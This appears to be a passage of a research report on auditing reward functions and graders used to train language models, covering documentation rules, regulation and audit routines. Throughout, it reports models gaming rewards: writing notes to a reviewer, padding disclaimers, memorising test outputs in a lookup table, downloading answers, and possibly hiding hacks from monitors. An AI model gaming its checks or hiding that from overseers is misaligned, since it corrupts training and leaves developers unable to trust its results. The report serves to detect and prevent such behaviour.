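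Other researchers have added safeguards. In two studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, the software would not open the test data until the plan was on file. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of how language models learn and lose rules, lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable one as a pass. Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted that the sufficiency grader would lead to padding but had no timestamp to prove it, so they call the result predicted rather than preregistered.

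### Existing forms of documentation

Reward Reports are the existing format closest to an audit record. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), they have six sections. In one, designers give their performance metrics and expected failure modes. In another, they state which outside organisations the system will deal with and how it will stay accountable to them. Designers also have to keep reassessing the system after deployment. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) expresses the hope that such reports will eventually support official certification. The reports cover the intended objective and later surprises well, but neither paper's description of them mentions an attacker, a search budget or failed attacks.

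A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Some versions also record doubts, called defeaters, and the answers to them. For example, a developer might claim that the maths grader rejects contradictory answers and cite 600 generated cases. A reviewer could object that all the cases were in English, and the objection would stay in the record until someone tested other languages. Safety cases don't prescribe particular tests, and the people writing them can just collect evidence for a conclusion they already believe. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, an official review found that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that this assumption had undermined its safety case.

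Bank regulators emphasise who does the checking. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. Weak auditors often lack that influence. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies dropped the detailed treatment of separate reporting lines and explicit authority to challenge developers. The new guidance has only a short passage on documentation, and banks face no supervisory criticism merely for ignoring the guidance. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple rule-based software, so it would cover neither a language model judge nor a typical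 maths checker.

The EU AI Act requires more documentation. Under the original text, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, providers of high-risk systems must document what the system is "designed to optimise for" and why its performance metrics are appropriate. They must also keep test logs, dated and signed test reports, and a description of relevant changes over the system's life. Annex IV doesn't require them to set limits before testing or to state how hard anyone tried to exploit the metric, so a provider could comply with signed reports of weak tests.

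These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for one main group of high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must keep technical documentation, including details of the development process, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

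A developer could take the practice of recording doubts from safety cases, the independent reviewer from bank guidance and the signed logs from Annex IV. The developer would still have to add a description of the attacker, its budget and its failed attempts.

### What to publish

Publishing the full audit record would let outsiders check the audit, but it could also teach models how to pass it. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-bench Pro, they found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. An exploit published on a public website could similarly end up in a future model's training data, or an agent could find it during a task.

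Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot correct tests they have not seen. OpenAI's engineers could find faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public. One compromise is to publish a sample. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, has 100 public tasks and 150 held-out ones. Another is to publish an exploit together with its repair, as Rajan did by sending DeepSWE's maintainers a new test for each hackable task.

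For a training reward, the developer can safely publish most of the record, including the claims, limits, error rates, attacker and budget. Test cases still in use and unrepaired exploits should go only to the developer and an independent auditor. The developer can publish hashes of these files so outsiders can later check that nobody has altered them. Once a repair has passed its own tests and the old grader is out of use, the developer has much less reason to keep the exploit secret.

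### A sample record

This invented record covers the maths grader and the four earlier claims about it. It shows how a grader can pass a generated test of a claim and an attacker can then refute that claim.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Correct final answers to school competition problems. Reasoning doesn't count. |
| Planned use | GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model for up to 400 steps |
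| Grader | Version 2.3, with hashes of the code, answer extractor and key on file. A crash scores 0. |
| Limits, fixed on 2 November 2026 before testing | 1. Rejects at most 1% of equivalent rewrites in each category. 2. Accepts no contradictory answers. 3. Irrelevant text never turns a 0 into a 1, and turns at most 1% of 1s into 0s. 4. A better answer never scores lower. |
| Reference | Exact comparison by algebra software, with two mathematicians for disputed cases. They agreed on 48 of the 50 cases that both marked. |
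| Attacker | A named model version from another developer, with access to the grader's code and 1,500 attempts. It found 14 of 20 planted flaws. |
| Confirmatory results | 1. **Failed:** rejected 41 of 1,000 punctuation rewrites, 3 of 1,000 fractions and 0 of 1,000 decimals. 2. **Failed:** accepted 0 of 600 generated contradictions (upper bound 0.5%), but the attacker found an exploit. 3. Passed: 0 of 600 changed from 0 to 1, and 2 of 600 from 1 to 0. 4. Passed: 0 of 300 scored lower (upper bound 1%). |
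| All attacks | 3 succeeded, each by listing every whole number from 0 to 100 as the answer. The grader blocked 1,482, 11 gave the correct answer, and 4 ran out of time. |
| Exploratory finding | Most punctuation failures involved a full stop inside the answer box. |
| Dismissed flags | 7, because the grader rejected a decimal where the problem asked for a fraction in lowest terms. 1 more remains unresolved. |
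| Repairs | Version 2.4 accepts a list only if the key contains one, and ignores a final full stop. The exploit passes version 2.3 and fails version 2.4. All 40 reserved correct solutions pass. |
| Retest of version 2.4 | New cases met all four limits. The worst category was punctuation, with 6 of 1,000 rejected. A second attacker, from a third developer, failed in all 1,000 attempts. No upper bound, because the attempts were not independent. |
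| Not tested | Answers in languages other than English, and anything the policy might learn during training |
| Void if | Anyone changes the grader, extractor or key; training uses a larger model or more than 400 steps; the policy gains access to the grader's files; someone reproduces a new exploit; or the test cases leak |
| Signed | Tester and reviewer, 20 November 2026. Neither worked on the grader. |

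## When to test, who decides and when to test again

To keep a flawed reward out of training, a developer has to test it before the run starts. But some flaws appear only after a policy has spent days optimising the reward, so testing has to continue during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company under pressure testing its training environments, which are tasks packaged with their files, tools and grader, both before and during runs.

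### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had started writing these notes even when the prompt didn't. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before these behaviors appeared, changed the environments and resumed. This worked because Anthropic noticed the problem early. It had detected an older model's tendency to hack rewards, that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training.

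By spring, an automated system was reviewing every environment before and during training, but Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that misconfigurations had caused a fraction of runs to train on the model's private reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model could learn to hide its reasoning.

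In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and rewards and environments now have to meet an agreed specification. Environment owners used the pause to test and repair their environments, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another run. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The flags covered broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the figure is not an estimate of how many rewards were exploitable.

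In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Other flaws went undetected. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Anthropic reports all of this as fact, but it infers the benefit. It "suspects" that quality control may have prevented more severe incidents, and thinks the spring's work is a major reason its production models are unlikely to seek reward in more dangerous ways. Its main evidence is that a model it deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments behaved far worse in simulations than its production models did. This is good evidence that a lot of reward hacking can do damage. But to measure what the review achieved, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model on the environments as they were before April.

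A developer could avoid a freeze by using environments in training only after they pass review. If a team builds 100 environments a week but can review only 80, the backlog then delays new environments instead of weakening the review.

### Routines at three other developers

Three technical reports describe similar work in more detail. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) from IQuest Research. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained teams of agents in 147 environments.

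| | MiMo-V2.6 | Avalon-M1 | IQuest-Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Four audited attempts at each coding task, eight reruns to check that verdicts are stable, and repeated attacks | Audits of the environments | The reference solution must pass and an empty one must fail; an agent looks for leaked answers |
| During training | Regular audits; confirmed hacks get zero reward | An audit every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions | Software blocks forbidden actions; confirmed hacks are left out of training |
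| Reported result | Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories | 305 fixes in 114 code repositories | No hack rate in the main text |

Xiaomi's auditing agent receives all four attempts along with the task description, the tests and the reference solution. It works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt, and compares its judgement with the reward. A separate attacker then searches the environments for exploits. It found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in earlier training, and after each round of repairs it found more. Xiaomi stopped when the attacker could no longer exploit any environment.

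Zarov and colleagues would expect training to reveal further exploits even then. They call the policy "the most thorough auditor" because many types of flaw first appeared in training sessions rather than in code review. In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler, and the grader renamed the variables in its test programs to try to catch memorised answers. One agent ran the sample programs through a real compiler available in the environment, stored the outputs in a table, and looked them up with a key that ignored variable names. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289.

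One of their much simpler checks is to look for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which often means that a constant answer earns credit. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program got that score, which was 75% of the best honest result.

Developers also have to decide what to do with the hacked attempts they find. Suppose four of a group's 16 attempts pass, and one of those four is a hack. Xiaomi's basic advantage is the reward minus the group's average, so the hack would get $1 - 4/16 = +0.75$. Setting its reward to zero changes its advantage to $0 - 3/16 = -0.19$, so training makes the hack less likely. IQuest drops the attempt, so the policy learns nothing from it.

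Punishing detected hacks is more direct, but it also rewards a policy for hiding them. Anthropic modified a monitor for its training environments to avoid giving the model that incentive. The same incentive makes Xiaomi's 2% rate of confirmed hacks hard to interpret, because it could mean fewer hacks or less visible ones. The rate could also amount to many hacks, since each training step used about 25,000 trajectories and 2% of those would be 500.

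### Who should decide

The person who writes a reward function knows its purpose and can often tell at once whether a strange, high-scoring answer exposes a flaw in it. But that person may have a deadline, or may work for a vendor who is paid for each accepted task. An outside tester has no such stake, but usually can't see enough of the reward function to judge it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, observes that the reward function is often the part a reviewer still can't audit.

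Outsiders can find many flaws when they have access to the environments. Zarov and colleagues used environments from several other developers and found that 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, about a fifth, still had the finished code on the repository's main branch. These may not be the versions Xiaomi used in its own run, so the finding doesn't prove that its attacker missed anything, but it does show that developers can release environments that still contain the answers.

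It makes sense for the reward's author to write the claims and explain disputed cases, and for someone who gains nothing from approval to choose the attacker and run the tests. Either should be able to stop a reward from entering training, but the author shouldn't be able to approve it alone. Someone who has authority over the training run and won't be blamed for delaying it should make the final decision. In a small company, two teams can test each other's rewards.

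Anthropic's experience suggests that dismissed flags need checking too. If the audit record includes a reason for each dismissal, a second reviewer can recheck a random sample. For example, if a recheck of 50 out of 200 dismissals finds five mistakes, about 20 of the 200 were probably wrong.

### What outside-audit rules require

On 29 September 2026, six US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company must have internal controls that monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", an internal team that checks the controls, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses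 whether the controls work as intended. A committee of the board receives the reports. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These clauses don't mention reward functions, graders or training environments. An auditor could examine whether a company's existing review of its rewards works, but the clauses don't require a company without such a review to start one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the approach as voluntary self-policing. The developers of MiMo, Avalon and IQuest have not signed the accord.

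An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month. But a yearly audit can't approve each reward before training, because environments may change every few days. At most, it can check that the company has a process for approving rewards. For now, developers have to set up that process themselves.

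### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that passing a test once is never enough, because "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". A stronger policy may find exploits that a weaker one couldn't, and a grader that used to separate good work from bad may later give everything the same score.

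When the team trained a model to fix software bugs, they removed later changes from the repositories and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Some attempts still retrieved an existing solution, and these passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% of all attempts. The team therefore added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and penalised suspicious searches. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent inspected new attempts and added any recurring shortcut to the monitor's list.

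| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have preferred the model that cheated more. However, the same monitor shaped the training and counted the shortcuts, so some of the measured improvement may come from shortcuts it no longer recognised. The experiment also compared an updated monitor only with no monitor, and a monitor with a fixed list might have done nearly as well.

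Another of the team's experiments suggests that a better fixed reward can sometimes solve the problem. When they trained a model to build web pages, judges that looked at code and screenshots encouraged longer and longer code, but a judge that scored recordings of the page in use did not.

The team's statement is too strong as a universal claim. A rule that rewards winning at Go stays correct however good the player becomes. The team also calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation, but the theorem it cites from Skalse and colleagues doesn't show that training will find the hacks. The claim is more plausible for rewards that leave out part of what the developer wants, which includes most rewards for coding, writing and conversation.

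### Changing the grader during training

The Qwen team proposes changing the graders as the policy changes. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea for writing and role-play. Every five training steps, an AI agent examined recent responses and their scores, looked for weaknesses in the reward and proposed changes. The system then rescored the same responses under the old reward and each proposed one. It adopted a proposed reward only if the new scores corrected the bad ones without disturbing the good ones.

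Li and colleagues tested whether the changes themselves mattered by using the final version of the reward throughout a new run.

| | Writing score | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Final reward, fixed throughout | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Reward that changed during training | 57.0 | 65.7 |

This is a more direct test of the Qwen team's claim than their own experiment. Revising the reward had a small advantage for writing and a substantial one for role-play, where the fixed reward produced no improvement. But the fixed reward was the final one, which had adapted to a policy late in training, so it may have suited an untrained policy badly. A different fixed reward might have done better. The policy was also small, at 4 billion parameters. Regular revisions also add to the cost of training.

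A changing grader has another cost, which is that scores from different weeks stop being comparable. Suppose a policy scores 0.70 in the first week. The developer then makes the grader stricter, and in the second week the policy scores 0.62. It may have got worse, or the grader may simply be harder to please. The developer can find out by scoring both weeks' policies with both graders on the same tasks:

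| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| First week's policy | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Second week's policy | 0.78 | 0.62 |

In this invented case the policy improved according to both graders, although the training log shows a fall.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, build this kind of discipline into a system that improves AI agents by editing their code. The system freezes each learned grader for a fixed period. At the end of the period, a new grader can replace it only by scoring higher on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with human or objective labels. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old grader. If each grader's estimated score on the anchor is within $\eta$ of its true score $Q$, then

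$$Q_{\text{new}} \geq Q_{\text{old}} - 2\eta.$$

With an error of 0.02, for example, the new grader can be at most 0.04 worse than the old one. Rescoring old work takes computation, so the system replaces the grader less and less often. If each replacement comes twice as long after the start of the search as the previous one, rescoring uses at most twice the original evaluation budget.

The guarantee covers only what the anchor measures. An anchor made of easy cases also stops being useful once every candidate gets them right. For tasks with no anchor, such as writing a scientific paper, Iacob and colleagues compare agents only within a period and use fixed outside judges to score the winners afterwards.

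### When to test again

Some retests should follow a schedule, because a policy changes during training even if nobody edits anything. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, recommends the same kind of comparison as in a trial run, using a panel of graders the policy has never trained on as the reference. A developer who repeatedly picks the saved model with the best panel score will gradually make the panel less reliable as a reference.

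Other retests should follow particular events:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the grader or answer key, or a provider updates the model that acts as judge | Rerun the reserved correct and incorrect answers, then attack the new version |
| New tasks join the training mix | Check that the reference passes and an empty answer fails, then audit a few attempts at each task |
| A stronger model starts training, or the run continues past its planned length | Measure error rates on the new outputs and repeat the attack with a stronger attacker |
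| The policy gains a tool, file access or a network connection | Search for leaked answers and for ways to alter the scoring |
| Someone finds an exploit | Look for it in every environment that shares the code |
| Scores jump, or many attempts get exactly the same score | Read the highest-scoring attempts |
| The training score rises but the panel's score doesn't | Pause, find where the two diverged, and consider going back to an earlier copy of the model |

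A repair is also a reason to test again. After Zarov and colleagues removed the answers from the history of one set of repositories, a later audit found that 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, while the others scored 0.05.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

A further test is worth roughly $pcL$ at most, where $p$ is the chance that an undiscovered flaw will ruin a training run, $L$ is the loss if it does, and $c$ is the share of such flaws that the test would catch in time. *MiMo-V2.6* puts the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model at $2.6 million. If an undiscovered flaw had a 10% chance of ruining a run of that size, a test that caught half of such flaws in time would be worth up to $130,000. By comparison, hardening 10,000 tasks at the $1.45 each that Zeng and colleagues recorded would cost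 about $14,500. For a $500 experiment with the same probabilities, the test would be worth at most $25.

The developer has to guess $p$ and $c$, and the cost of computing is only part of $L$. A habit that reaches a released model can do far more damage than a wasted run. A developer might therefore use levels like these:

| Use of the score | Before use | During use | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
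| Choosing between drafts that a person will read | A few generated tests | Occasional spot checks | The author |
| Short training run with a small model that has no outside access | Generated tests, labelled outputs and one attack | Comparison with a reference at the end | The author and a colleague from another team |
| Long training run with a capable agent that can run code | All of the above, attackers from more than one developer, and a trial run | Audits every few days, frequent saved copies and an unseen panel | Someone independent of the author, with power to stop the run |

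The level of testing should depend on everything that uses the grader. If 100 minor environments share one program for extracting answers, a single bug can corrupt all of them, so that program needs the most thorough testing even if none of the environments would need that much on its own.
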